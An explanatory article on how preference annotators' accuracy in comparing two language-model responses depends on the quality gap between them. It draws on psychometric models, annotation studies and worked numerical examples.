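# Measuring How Annotator Accuracy Depends on the Quality Gap Between Two Responses

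## Preference annotation and the errors annotators make

In preference annotation, an annotator reads two responses that a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) has given to the same request and says which is better. Developers rely on these comparisons because most requests have no answer key. There is no single correct letter of complaint, for example, but a person who reads two attempts can usually say which they would rather send. The annotator is normally a person, but when a developer uses another language model instead, that model is called an LLM judge.

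Annotators make mistakes when they overlook a wrong date, get tired, or mistake a confident tone for knowledge. They make far more mistakes on some pairs of responses than on others, so an accuracy figure such as 75% is hard to interpret unless we know which pairs it was measured on. Researchers study this by varying the pairs and measuring how the error rate changes.

### One comparison from start to finish

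In the basic form of preference annotation, a crowdworker reads a prompt and two responses, shown in random order, and clicks on the response she thinks is better. This choice becomes the label. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used this form in *AlpacaFarm*, a platform for studying how models learn from human feedback. They gave 34 candidates a test of 25 questions and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' answers more than 70% of the time.

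Some studies ask annotators how strongly they prefer a response, as well as which one they prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns whether chatbots should draw on what they remember about a user, let people rate either response as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Of the 821 judgments that passed the quality checks, 148 were ties.

Developers use preference labels to train chatbots and to rank systems. To train a chatbot, they first train a reward model, which learns to give higher scores to the responses people chose, and then adjust the chatbot until its responses score well. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot on the labelled pairs. To rank systems, developers compare their win rates, the share of comparisons each system wins against a fixed opponent.

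### One question, three pairs

Suppose the prompt is "How long does sunlight take to reach the Earth?" and one response correctly says about eight minutes, since the Sun is roughly 150 million kilometres away and light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second. The annotator might see it next to any of three other responses.

- In the nonsense pair, the rival is a recipe for lentil soup.
- In the wrong-figure pair, the rival is the same text with "twelve minutes" in place of "eight minutes".
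- In the confident pair, the rival also gives twelve minutes, but it runs to three paragraphs, opens by declaring the matter settled beyond dispute, and adds some true facts about Mercury.

Nearly everyone who reads the nonsense pair will get it right. Judging the wrong-figure pair takes knowledge or a little arithmetic (150 million divided by 300,000 is 500 seconds), and an annotator who can use neither can only guess. On the confident pair, the same annotator may do worse than chance, because the length and tone give her a reason to pick the wrong response.

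In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers rate responses in pairs, and included some responses that answered a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated the mismatched response lower over 97% of the time. But when a separate group of crowdworkers marked which responses contained factual errors, they found fewer than the researchers did on careful checking, and the shortfall grew when the researchers had told the model to write authoritatively. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own checks are not a neutral standard, though only a very unusual bias in those checks would produce that pattern.

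Length seems to have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely a language model's answer was to be correct, given its explanation. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Neither experiment quite tested the confident pair, since participants assessed responses one by one and did not have to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. It is a fairly safe inference that annotators would also choose wrongly more often.

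Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the annotator picks the response that is better by a stated standard. The answer that counts as correct is called the gold label, and working out how to get one is hard. Agreement is the share of comparisons in which two annotators give the same answer. It can be high even when accuracy is low, because both annotators may miss the same mistakes. The quality gap is how much better one response is than the other, on a scale that each study has to define. The gap is large in the nonsense pair and, on most scales, much smaller in the wrong-figure pair.

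The confident pair has about the same quality gap as the wrong-figure pair, at least for a reader who wants the travel time and has no use for Mercury. Unlike the wrong-figure pair, it also has a surface difference, which is a difference in length, format, tone or style that need not be a difference in quality. Surface differences can distort a ranking. In the human evaluation by Dubois and colleagues, their own small model won 55.1% of its comparisons against the common opponent, while ChatGPT won 52.9%. The margins of error overlap, but they were surprised that the small model matched ChatGPT at all. They explained that they had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters, and their annotators liked longer responses.

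In the sunlight example, invented but plausible error rates would be 3% on nonsense pairs, 25% on wrong-figure pairs and 55% on confident pairs. An annotator with these rates would err on about 10% of a batch with 80 nonsense pairs and ten of each other kind. Working with the same care, she would err on about 36% of a batch with ten nonsense pairs and 45 of each other kind. Either figure would look respectable in a report on data quality. The 55% error rate on confident pairs is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

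### The assumption of equal carelessness

Much of the work on noisy labels treats errors as equally likely on every pair. For instance, to imitate the inconsistency of human annotators, Dubois and colleagues took labels from LLM judges and flipped 25% of them at random. They left out the flips when they ranked systems, because uniform noise does not change the order. If a system deserves to win a share *w* of its comparisons and a quarter of the labels flip, it will appear to win 0.25 + 0.5*w*, so the better system still comes out ahead, by half the margin. This argument fails if the flips depend on the pair. For example, if annotators make mistakes mostly when the worse response is longer, their errors favor the wordier system, and more data will not remove that bias.

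A more careful version of the assumption comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, who study how a company should check and pay its annotators. In their model one of two things happens each time an annotator meets a pair. With probability *η* (the Greek letter eta, which they call the commitment level) she treats the pair with care, and her label follows the preference that people in general have about it. Otherwise she tosses a coin. If *p* is the probability that a careful person prefers response A, then

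P(label is A) = *η* × *p* + (1 − *η*) × ½.

The commitment level is the same for every pair, which Liu and colleagues describe as "a simplified case". With *η* = 0.8, a pair where 98% of careful readers prefer A is labeled A about 88% of the time, and a pair where 55% do is labeled A 54% of the time. The formula therefore allows for noisier labels on close pairs, but it holds the rate of carelessness fixed, so one label in five is a coin toss however large the quality gap between the responses.

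The coin toss can lower accuracy towards one half but never below it. If annotators pick the wrong answer on most confident pairs, the formula can represent this only through *p*, as careful people preferring the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues accept this, since they hold that preference data usually has no true label and that annotators may legitimately differ. For someone measuring accuracy against a gold label it is a serious gap, because the formula has no separate term for errors like that of an annotator misled by three assured paragraphs, who was not careless in the sense of *η*.

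Repeated labels could test the assumption that annotators are equally careless on every pair. Liu and colleagues propose to monitor annotators by showing them some pairs twice. An annotator who picks at random repeats her answer half the time, while a committed annotator fails to repeat hers with a small probability *δ*/2. If an annotator is committed with probability *η*, the rate at which she agrees with herself is ½ + *η*(1 − *δ*)/2, which is 86% for *η* = 0.8 and *δ* = 0.1. This rate does not depend on the pair, so if people repeat themselves much less often on close pairs than on clear ones, the expression is wrong as it stands.

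*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small test of this kind. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 cases (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. This 15-point difference is what one would expect if closeness matters, but its 95% margin of error is about 22 points either way, even before accounting for the data coming from only ten people. A study would need about 150 repeats in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference this large. The labels "slightly" and "much" also reflect how strongly participants felt on the first day, which is only a rough substitute for a measured quality gap.

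Even a large, clean result would not quite settle whether carelessness varies from pair to pair. Careful readers can also waver over close calls, so the result could still be explained by a constant *η* and a *δ* that varies between pairs. Isolating carelessness requires pairs that no attentive reader could get wrong. Every error on those pairs is a wrong random guess, so the error rate is (1 − *η*)/2. If annotators err on 2% of such pairs when the responses are short and on 10% when they are long, then commitment (*η*) falls from 0.96 to 0.80 and therefore depends on the pair.

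In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to read them, and recorded the movements. People often decided before they had finished reading. The words they skipped were mostly near the ends of the responses, and they skipped more of the response they went on to reject. So annotators' care varies even within a single pair, which a model with one coin toss per pair cannot represent. de Langis and colleagues found no link between how much of the text people covered and how often they disagreed, and concluded that skimming does not necessarily harm the labels. This is only partly reassuring, because if everybody skips the last paragraph, a mistake there will not show up as disagreement.

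Researchers who build training methods for noisy labels have started to drop the assumption of a constant error rate. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), existing methods mostly assume uniform error rates, although errors in preference data typically depend on the particular case. In some of the experiments in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), labels are more likely to flip when the two responses have closer reward scores, and the average flip rate is 20% or 40%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes the chance of a flip depend on the content and on the relation between the two responses. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) applies a similar rule to judgments about which of two preferences is stronger, and calls it more realistic than uniform flipping.

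This rule for simulating errors is probably more realistic, but it is still a guess about how people behave. Reward model scores don't settle the question either, because the model learns them from the same labels whose errors are in question. Measuring how human accuracy depends on the gap requires showing people pairs of known difficulty and counting their mistakes.

### Three designs and the difficulty they share

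In a planted-error experiment, the researcher adds a known mistake to a copy of a sound response and varies how serious the mistake is. In a quality-ladder experiment, the researcher produces several responses to one prompt, in order of increasing quality, and has annotators compare them. In a re-annotation study, the researcher groups existing labeled pairs by how much the two responses differ in length and style, then collects new judgments to see in which groups the old labels agree least with the new ones.

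The sunlight pairs use planted errors (the soup is an extreme case). *JudgmentBench* (2026) instead had human annotators compare responses to legal tasks at different quality levels, such as excellent against good. They preferred the higher level in 66.9% of judgments. The better responses also tended to be longer, and the study estimates that about 66% of the advantage over chance is associated with length, though this estimate depends on an assumption about length's effect. The researchers do not call this bias, because a good legal answer may need the extra words to deal with edge cases. A quality gap and a surface difference can therefore occur together, and a count of wins alone cannot show which of them the annotators responded to.

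Planted errors and quality ladders both use constructed pairs, which a researcher makes for the experiment by editing, degrading or prompting. Re-annotation normally uses natural pairs, which come from ordinary use or data collection and have no deliberate quality difference. The central difficulty is that researchers control the quality gap best in the pairs that least resemble ordinary data. The responses in the wrong-figure pair differ only in one number. When two chatbots answer the same question independently, their responses differ in dozens of ways, and nobody has set the size of the quality gap.

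Natural pairs also tend to be close in quality. In three of the four public datasets that *How Humans Help LLMs* examines, the preference is vague for most pairs, according to estimates that come partly from trained preference models. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that questions used to check annotators should have a highly certain answer and look like the normal ones. Certain answers are easiest to find where the quality gap is wide, but wide gaps are unusual in many datasets, so these pairs may stand out. A pair that differs in a single word can have a certain answer and a small gap, but the annotator will look straight at that word, whereas nothing directs her attention this way when she compares two independent answers.

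## The accuracy curve and how to estimate it

An experiment that counts mistakes at several known quality gaps gives a few points on a graph of accuracy against the gap. The line through them is the accuracy curve, which psychologists call a psychometric function. It normally starts near 50%, where there is no gap, and levels off a little below 100%. Much of the mathematics goes back to the 1920s, when psychologists wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting.

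### Where the curve comes from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on different occasions may choose differently. He supposed that the excellence a person sees in a sample varies from one look to the next around a typical value, and he called the spread of these impressions the discriminal dispersion. The person picks whichever sample seems better at that moment, so the worse one wins fairly often if the typical values are close and rarely if they are far apart.

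If the impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the share of wins gives the distance between the samples:

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x* × √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*rσ*₁*σ*₂).

Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the typical values, *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the dispersions, and *r* is the correlation between the two impressions, which is positive if a generous mood raises both. *x* is the share of wins converted to standard deviations, so it is 0 for 50% and about 0.67 for 75%. In the simplest version, with equal dispersions and no correlation, a sample that wins 75% of the time is about 0.95 dispersions better.

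Equal dispersions are a strong assumption. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, in which each dispersion is 1.5 times the one before. B beats A in 71% of judgments and C beats B equally often, but the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. Two steps of a quality ladder can therefore differ in size even when annotators are equally accurate on both.

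In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler model. Each item has a positive worth *π*, and A beats B with probability *π*_A/(*π*_A + *π*_B), so an item of worth 3 beats an item of worth 1 three-quarters of the time. This probability equals F(log *π*_A − log *π*_B), where F(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through ½ at *x* = 0. Thurstone's simplest version differs only in using the cumulative normal curve for F. According to Bradley's 1982 review, *Paired Comparisons*, the two models give very similar results in practice.

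Bradley found that the model usually fit his data on food and consumer products. When it failed to fit, one product often had a characteristic the others lacked, which may have swayed the tasters. Surface differences between responses could cause the same problem in preference annotation, and the remedy is to include them in the model. The entry *Bradley Terry model* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes a version by A. Springall in which log worth is a weighted sum of measured properties. The difference in log worth between two responses is then a weighted sum of the differences in their properties.

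### The formula and a worked example

Two more terms, for position and for carelessness, complete the formula. If A is the response the annotator sees first, then

P(choose A) = *l*/2 + (1 − *l*) × F(*b* × *d* + *g* × *z* + *c*).

- *d* is the quality gap, positive if A is better and negative if B is. *b* is the annotator's sensitivity, or how strongly each unit of gap moves her towards the better response.
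- *z* is the surface difference, for instance how much longer A is than B, and *g* is the pull it has on her.
- *c* is her position bias, positive if she leans towards whatever comes first.
- *l* is the lapse rate, the share of comparisons she answers by tossing a coin.

Setting *l* = 1 − *η* gives the formula of Liu, Wang and colleagues, with their *p* written out in full and a separate term, *g* × *z*, for the effect of surface features.

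Suppose a researcher has built a quality ladder, and an annotator has *b* = 1.2 per step, *l* = 0.06 and no position bias. At a gap of one step, F(1.2) is 0.769, so her accuracy is 0.03 + 0.94 × 0.769, or about 75%. Now suppose the responses also differ in length, which shifts the argument of F by 0.8. The table gives her accuracy in each case.

| Quality gap | No surface difference | Length favors the worse response | Length favors the better response |
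|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 75.2% | 59.3% | 85.8% |
| 2 steps | 89.2% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| 3 steps | 94.5% | 91.6% | 95.9% |

Her threshold, the gap at which she is right 75% of the time, is almost exactly one step when the lengths match and about 1.65 steps when the worse response is longer. The extra length cancels two thirds of a step (0.8 divided by 1.2), so she does worse than chance on any smaller gap. At half a step, she is right 45% of the time. Psychologists call the gap at which the two answers are equally likely the point of subjective equality. *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions* (2023) explains that a shift in this point may indicate a bias, while the slope of the curve measures precision.

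Average accuracy can hide nearly all of this effect. If the better response is longer in half of the one-step pairs and shorter in the other half, overall accuracy is 72.5%, less than three points below the figure for matched lengths. If the better response is nearly always longer, as it tended to be in *JudgmentBench*, the data come mostly from the right-hand column, and a curve fitted without *z* would overestimate annotators' sensitivity. Separating *b* from *g* requires many pairs in which the worse response is longer.

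### Which pairs identify which parameter

Null pairs isolate position bias because *d* and *z* are both zero when the two responses are identical, so any uneven split is due to *c* or to chance. If the annotator in the example picked the first response in 56% of null pairs, *c* would be about 0.26. She would then be right on 79% of one-step pairs when the better response came first and 71% when it came second.

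Most studies handle position bias by shuffling the order. Bradley notes that, under the models of order effects he reviews, balancing the two orders does not exactly cancel the bias. In this example, the average of the two orders is 74.9%, against 75.2% without bias. The error is trivial here but grows with *c*. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) argue in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* that order effects make pooled data uninterpretable, and they fit a separate curve to each order.

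Very easy pairs, such as the nonsense pair, identify the lapse rate, *l*. The annotator in the example would get 97% of them right. Even 200 such pairs would only narrow *l* to between about 1% and 11%, but assuming that nobody lapses can badly distort the fitted slope. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, give the example of an observer looking for a visual target at six levels of difficulty, with about 50 trials at each. She makes no mistakes at the easiest level until the last trial, when she blinks, guesses and is wrong. If the fitted curve allows no lapses, this one error cuts its slope from 1.045 to 0.560.

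This happens because a curve without lapses gives an error at the easiest level almost zero probability. Fitting selects the curve that makes the data most probable, and only a flatter curve can account for the error. When Wichmann and Hill let the upper end of the curve fall slightly below 100%, the slope was 1.062, close to its original value. They allow an error rate of up to 6% at the top of the curve, which corresponds to *l* = 0.12 here because their parameter counts only the lapses that end in a wrong answer.

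Adding a lapse rate to the model does not help much if the data contain no easy pairs. The documentation for the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting psychometric functions, gives an example in which changes in the lapse rate, slope and position of the curve offset one another, so many different curves fit about equally well.

Pairs with medium gaps are the most useful for estimating the slope. Compare the annotator in the example with a less sensitive one who has *b* = 0.9 and the same lapse rate. Their accuracies are 57.0% and 55.3% at a quarter of a step, where both are close to guessing, and 96.9% and 96.6% at six steps, where nearly all errors are lapses. At two steps they are 89.2% and 83.7%, a difference that a study of reasonable size can detect. Errors in the measured gap also flatten the curve, and collecting more judgments does not correct that.

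### Sensitivity and the tie criterion

Many annotation forms allow a tie. The answers then depend on sensitivity and also on the tie criterion, which is how large a difference an annotator demands before she names a winner. Bradley describes a model by Rao and Kupper (1967) that keeps the two apart. Leaving out lapses, position and surface, and writing *t* for the tie criterion, it becomes

P(choose A) = F(*b* × *d* − *t*) and P(choose B) = F(−*b* × *d* − *t*),

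and the remaining probability goes to ties.

Two hypothetical annotators have the same sensitivity, *b* = 1.2, and judge pairs one step apart. One is decisive (*t* = 0.2) and the other cautious (*t* = 1.5). The decisive annotator picks the better response in 73% of pairs and the worse one in 20%, and calls 7% ties. The cautious annotator picks the better response in 43% and the worse one in 6%, and calls 51% ties. Counting ties as errors makes the decisive annotator seem far better, by 73% to 43%. Dropping the ties makes the cautious annotator seem better, by 87% to 79%. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, counts a tie as half a win, which would give the decisive annotator 77% and the cautious one 68%. If neither could call a tie, both would score 77%.

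Under a different model, which Davidson proposed in 1970, ties leave the ratio of right to wrong choices unchanged, so accuracy stays at 77% when ties are dropped. Bradley considers the choice between the models a matter of intuitive appeal, because they give very similar results in applications. That may be fair for ranking products, but the choice matters for measuring how accurate annotators are.

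In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people chose a tie in 14% to 18% of 13,952 comparisons of arguments, depending on the aspect of quality, while some LLM judges did so in 63% to 74% of cases. Ties are more common when the gap is small. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzes votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of chatbots, but 21.1% among the pairs with the narrowest margins. Discarding ties therefore removes more of the close comparisons, and the study regards the resulting estimates as optimistic.

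Researchers can also discard close pairs after annotators have labeled them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on pairs where people judged one response "much better", because "slightly better" judgments were too inconsistent when repeated. This is a sensible way to get reliable test pairs, but accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on the pairs left out.

An annotator can also call a tie despite having some idea which response is better. *GenArena* (2026) tested an LLM judge on pairs of generated images for which people had picked a winner. With a tie option, the judge agreed with the people 54.9% of the time and called nearly 40% of the pairs ties. When it had to choose, agreement rose to 83.9%. If its other answers stayed the same, it must have picked the human favorite in more than 70% of the pairs it had called ties. *GenArena* calls this laziness, but a judge that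 named a winner only when it was confident would produce the same numbers. The test also doesn't show whether people behave this way.

Forced choice has the opposite weakness, since it mixes guesses with real judgments. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana point out that an undecided observer may have a habit, such as picking the first option when in doubt. A researcher who sees only forced choices cannot distinguish this observer from one who always has an opinion but leans towards the first option. In their simulations, data with an "undecided" answer gave more accurate estimates than the same number of forced choices. But the simulations assumed that observers are sometimes undecided, which is disputed. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* (2019) fitted models with and without an undecided state to 19 sets of data with clear decision biases. The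 model without an undecided state did better in all but one set, and it did better than a simplified indecision model in all 19.

Reversing the question is another way to find out whether a bias lies in what people perceive or in how they answer. *The length of a piece of string* (2026) had people compare lines, some intact and some broken into segments, and asked sometimes which was larger and sometimes which was smaller. This distinguishes people to whom intact lines look larger from people who pick the intact line when the comparison is difficult. A study of preference annotation could similarly ask "which is worse?" on some pairs. If annotators then choose the longer response less often, length has changed how good the responses seem to them. If they choose it more often under both questions, they are falling back on length when they cannot decide.

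The safest way to collect judgments for an accuracy curve is probably to let the annotator call a tie and then ask which response she would pick if she had to. The follow-up gives her forced-choice accuracy, and the ties show how large a difference she needs to see before she states a preference.

### How many judgments a curve needs

To estimate an accuracy *p* with a 95% margin of error of *m*, a study needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*² independent judgments at each gap level. With *p* = 0.75 and *m* = 0.05, that is 288 judgments per level, or 1,440 for a curve with five levels.

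Judgments by the same annotator are not independent, because a careful person tends to be right on all of her pairs. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*, where *k* is the number of judgments per annotator at a given level and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If *ρ* is 0.1 and each annotator judges ten pairs at one level, the factor is 1.9 and the study needs about 547 judgments at that level. If she instead judges two pairs at each of five levels, 317 judgments per level are enough. Spreading the pairs also lets the researcher compare the same person's accuracy across levels.

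For example, the evaluations in *Command A* each used 800 pairs and about 65 annotators, or roughly 12 pairs per person. If *ρ* were also 0.1 there, which is only a guess, the 800 judgments would carry about as much information as 375 independent ones. Ignoring ties, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% would grow from 3.5 to about 5 percentage points.

Reusing pairs reduces the effective sample size in the same way. A researcher might collect her 288 judgments by showing 12 pairs to 24 people each. With a correlation of 0.1 between judgments of the same pair, the effective sample size is 87 and the margin of error is about 9 points. She would learn much more about those 12 pairs than about others with the same gap.

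### Differences between annotators and between prompts

Pooling can hide disagreement as well as exaggerate precision. Bradley retells an early example in which two tasters compared pork roasts from hogs on three diets. One taster preferred the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other preferred it in 7 of 10. Together they gave the three diets 8, 12 and 10 wins, and a test on the pooled data found no difference between the diets because the tasters' preferences largely cancelled out. Thurstone had foreseen this problem and thought it safe to apply his law to a group unless the group was split by "prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen". Annotators who disagree about long answers fit that description fairly well.

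Averaging across annotators distorts the curve even when everyone prefers the better response. For example, two annotators with sensitivities of 0.4 and 2.0 and the usual lapse rate of 0.06 are right 68% and 95% of the time at a gap of two steps, which averages 82%. An annotator with the average sensitivity of 1.2 would be right 89% of the time. A single curve fitted to pooled answers is therefore flatter than the curve of a typical annotator.

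Ten or twenty judgments are too few to fit a separate curve to each annotator, so researchers usually fit everyone at once with a mixed model. The model gives each annotator a deviation from the average sensitivity, called a random effect, and estimates how widely these deviations spread. An annotator with few judgments gets an estimate close to the average, because her own data can't support a more extreme one.

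Studies of perception routinely use such mixed models. *Speed Overestimation of the Moving Away Object*, which examines the perceived speed of moving squares, gives each participant their own intercept (a leaning towards one answer) and slope. *Characterizing Human Perception of Speed Differences in Walking* (2025) fits logistic curves both person by person and with a mixed model. *Path integration from optic flow and the role of eye movements* (2026) uses a mixed model to improve statistical power and avoid distortions from averaging.

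For annotator *i* and prompt *j*, the expression inside F becomes

(*b* + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ) × *d* + (*g* + *w*ᵢ) × *z* + *c* + *s*ᵢ.

The terms *u*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the annotator's deviations in sensitivity, the influence of surface features, and position bias, respectively. The prompt's deviation *v*ⱼ adjusts the effect of the gap, because the same difference in quality may be obvious in a recipe and hard to see in a contract. A prompt intercept would make little sense when the order of responses is shuffled, because nothing about the prompt could favor the response that comes first.

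The published equations for the moving squares and for walking speed have no lapse term. Omitting it may be acceptable for attentive volunteers in a laboratory, but with crowdworkers it risks the flattening that Wichmann and Hill describe. A study of annotation should therefore estimate *l* along with the random effects.

### A fitted curve from human listeners

In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, Jepsen and Jensen (2026) fitted curves of this family to human judgments of sound. They cut 45 noisy speech recordings to four seconds each and cleaned them with four noise-removal programs. Their 92 volunteers compared the results with one another and with the original clean speech. Each recording appeared in three different pairings, for a total of 135 conditions.

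In one part of the study, listeners heard three clips, two of them identical, and had to find the odd one out. Someone who hears no difference will be right a third of the time, so the curve starts there:

P(correct) = ⅓ + ⅔ × F(*α* + *β* × *D*).

*D* is the gap between the two clips on an automatic measure of sound quality, and *α* and *β* set the position and slope of the curve. Listeners were right in 1,775 of 2,541 trials, or 70%. Accuracy for individual recordings, averaged over their pairings, ranged from 34% to 100%. Each recording had fewer than 60 judgments, so chance explains some of that range, but not most of it. The curve has no lapse term and does not account for differences between listeners.

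In the other part, listeners heard two clips and said which they would prefer for everyday listening, or that they had no preference. They stated a preference in 68% of trials. Jepsen and Jensen observe that this is slightly less than the 70% score in the odd-one-out test. However, that score includes lucky guesses. If listeners either hear the difference or guess at random, they heard it in about 55% of the odd-one-out trials. So some of the stated preferences may be between clips that the listeners could not tell apart, although finding the odd clip among three is also harder than comparing two.

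Even when listeners readily stated preferences, those preferences did not always favor one option overall. Jepsen and Jensen measure direction as the share who prefer A minus the share who prefer B. If 40% prefer A, 40% prefer B and 20% have no preference, then 80% state a preference but the direction is zero. Listeners on the whole preferred clean speech to the output of three of the programs, but showed no clear preference among those three. On average they liked the fourth program's output as much as the clean speech. Similarly, a low tie rate in preference annotation is weak evidence that annotators can see which response is better, because they may just be quick to state a preference or differ in taste.

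The results also depended heavily on the measure of the gap. PESQ, a widely used automatic score of speech quality, had a correlation of only 0.05 with how often listeners could tell two clips apart, while SQUIM-STOI, an estimate of intelligibility, had a correlation of 0.62. SCOREQ, another automatic score, best predicted which clip listeners preferred, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.31 for PESQ. A researcher who had used only PESQ would have found a nearly flat curve for telling clips apart, and might have attributed it to the listeners' hearing instead of the measure.

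## Where the correct answer and the size of the gap come from

To plot an accuracy curve, a researcher needs a gold label and a measured quality gap for each pair. A wrong gold label can make correct choices count as errors, and an inaccurate gap measurement can put a pair in the wrong place on the curve.

### Sources of a gold label

Researchers who construct their own pairs choose the gold label, so they know which response is meant to be better. If a researcher makes a response worse by changing "eight minutes" to "twelve minutes", an annotator who prefers the changed response is marked wrong. The label itself is wrong if the change did not have the intended effect. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, pairs situations where a remembered preference should shape the answer with situations where it should not. People who checked 200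 of these pairs confirmed a contrast in 98% of them but supported its intended direction in only 90%. An annotator who always agreed with the checkers would therefore score about 90% against the original labels.

Researchers can check math answers against a key, run tests on code, and compare answers about a source text with the relevant passage. An annotator makes an error by preferring a response that fails the check over one that passes. This label does not depend on anyone's taste, but it reflects only what the check tests. A response can reach the right answer through bad arithmetic and still pass. If both responses pass, the check cannot rank them, even if one is confusing.

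When experts decide the correct answer, an error is a disagreement with someone who has more knowledge or more time. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether LLM judges favor their own output, had a more experienced team label 210 responses, and its regular annotators agreed with that team 91% of the time on average. Both teams used the same guidelines, so the figure shows that the regular annotators understood them, but both teams would make the same errors if the guidelines favored the wrong qualities.

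If a pooled vote sets the correct answer, the majority is correct by definition. Voting reduces errors from independent slips. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right on 90% of pairs. But voting makes errors more common on pairs that mislead most people. If annotators are each right on 45% of the confident sunlight pairs, a majority of three would be right on 43%, and a majority of eleven on 37%.

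A reward model's score is even cheaper, but using it as the correct answer means counting an annotator as wrong for disagreeing with a model trained on earlier human votes, including mistaken ones. When Dubois and colleagues trained chatbots to earn higher scores from a reward model, people's preference for the responses rose at first, then fell while the scores kept rising. Several reward models together can help find doubtful labels, but people should check those labels before replacing them with the models' choices.

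### Expert labels on natural errors

The best example of careful expert labeling is in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024). Its dataset, ReaLMistake, contains 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, two language models from 2023. The models made these errors naturally, on tasks the researchers chose because the models often failed and people could determine whether a response was wrong: writing a math word problem that meets a list of requirements, checking a claim piece by piece against evidence, and spotting questions that rest on a false premise. GPT-4 made errors in about 62% of its responses and Llama 2 in about 80%.

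Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labeled the responses. One expert annotated each response and another verified the result. The work took about 90 hours in total, or six minutes per case. The responses were short, averaging no more than 168 tokens (word fragments), though the experts also had to read the inputs. Dubois and colleagues based crowdworkers' pay on an estimate that comparing two responses would usually take no more than a minute. Errors measured against expert labels therefore reflect haste as well as lack of knowledge.

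To see how well people could do the task, Kamoi and colleagues tested experts on 210 of the cases. The experts averaged 95.7 on F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged responses that really contain an error) with recall (the share of faulty responses that the expert flags). Their weakest result was a recall of 81.8% on GPT-4's word problems, which is consistent with finding 18 of 22 faulty responses. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, used as a judge, did far worse on some tasks. It caught only 6.8% of its own faulty responses on the claim-checking task, while experts caught 95.5%.

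These labels record whether a response contains an error, but not how serious the error is. They provide a gold label when only one response in a pair has an error, but they don't measure the quality gap. The high human scores are also partly due to the choice of tasks, since the researchers avoided questions of taste and removed the few cases (3.8%) where the verdict was subjective or the error fell outside their criteria.

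### Mistakes and differences of taste

Most preference annotation involves taste. If one response says sunlight takes eight minutes to reach Earth and the other says twelve, choosing the second is a mistake. But if both say eight and one adds facts about Mercury, two careful people can choose differently without either being wrong. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) asked the same crowdworkers a question with a correct answer and a question of taste about short arguments. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.83 on which side an argument supported and 0.12 on whether it was good enough to recommend for a speech.

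Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the causes of such disagreement in two public collections of labeled pairs, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators had opposing preferences that were more than slight on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to taste or unclear prompts. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. Disagreement on a pair could have several causes.

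The researchers conclude that annotator error explains only a minority of disagreements. That may be right, but their method cannot quite establish it, because they inferred annotators' reasons from the text of the responses. If some annotators chose the long wrong answer in the confident sunlight pair and others chose the short right one, they would also seem to disagree about length.

Asking annotators for their reasons gives better evidence. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if the annotator who had chosen it no longer accepted any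 explanation they had given for it.

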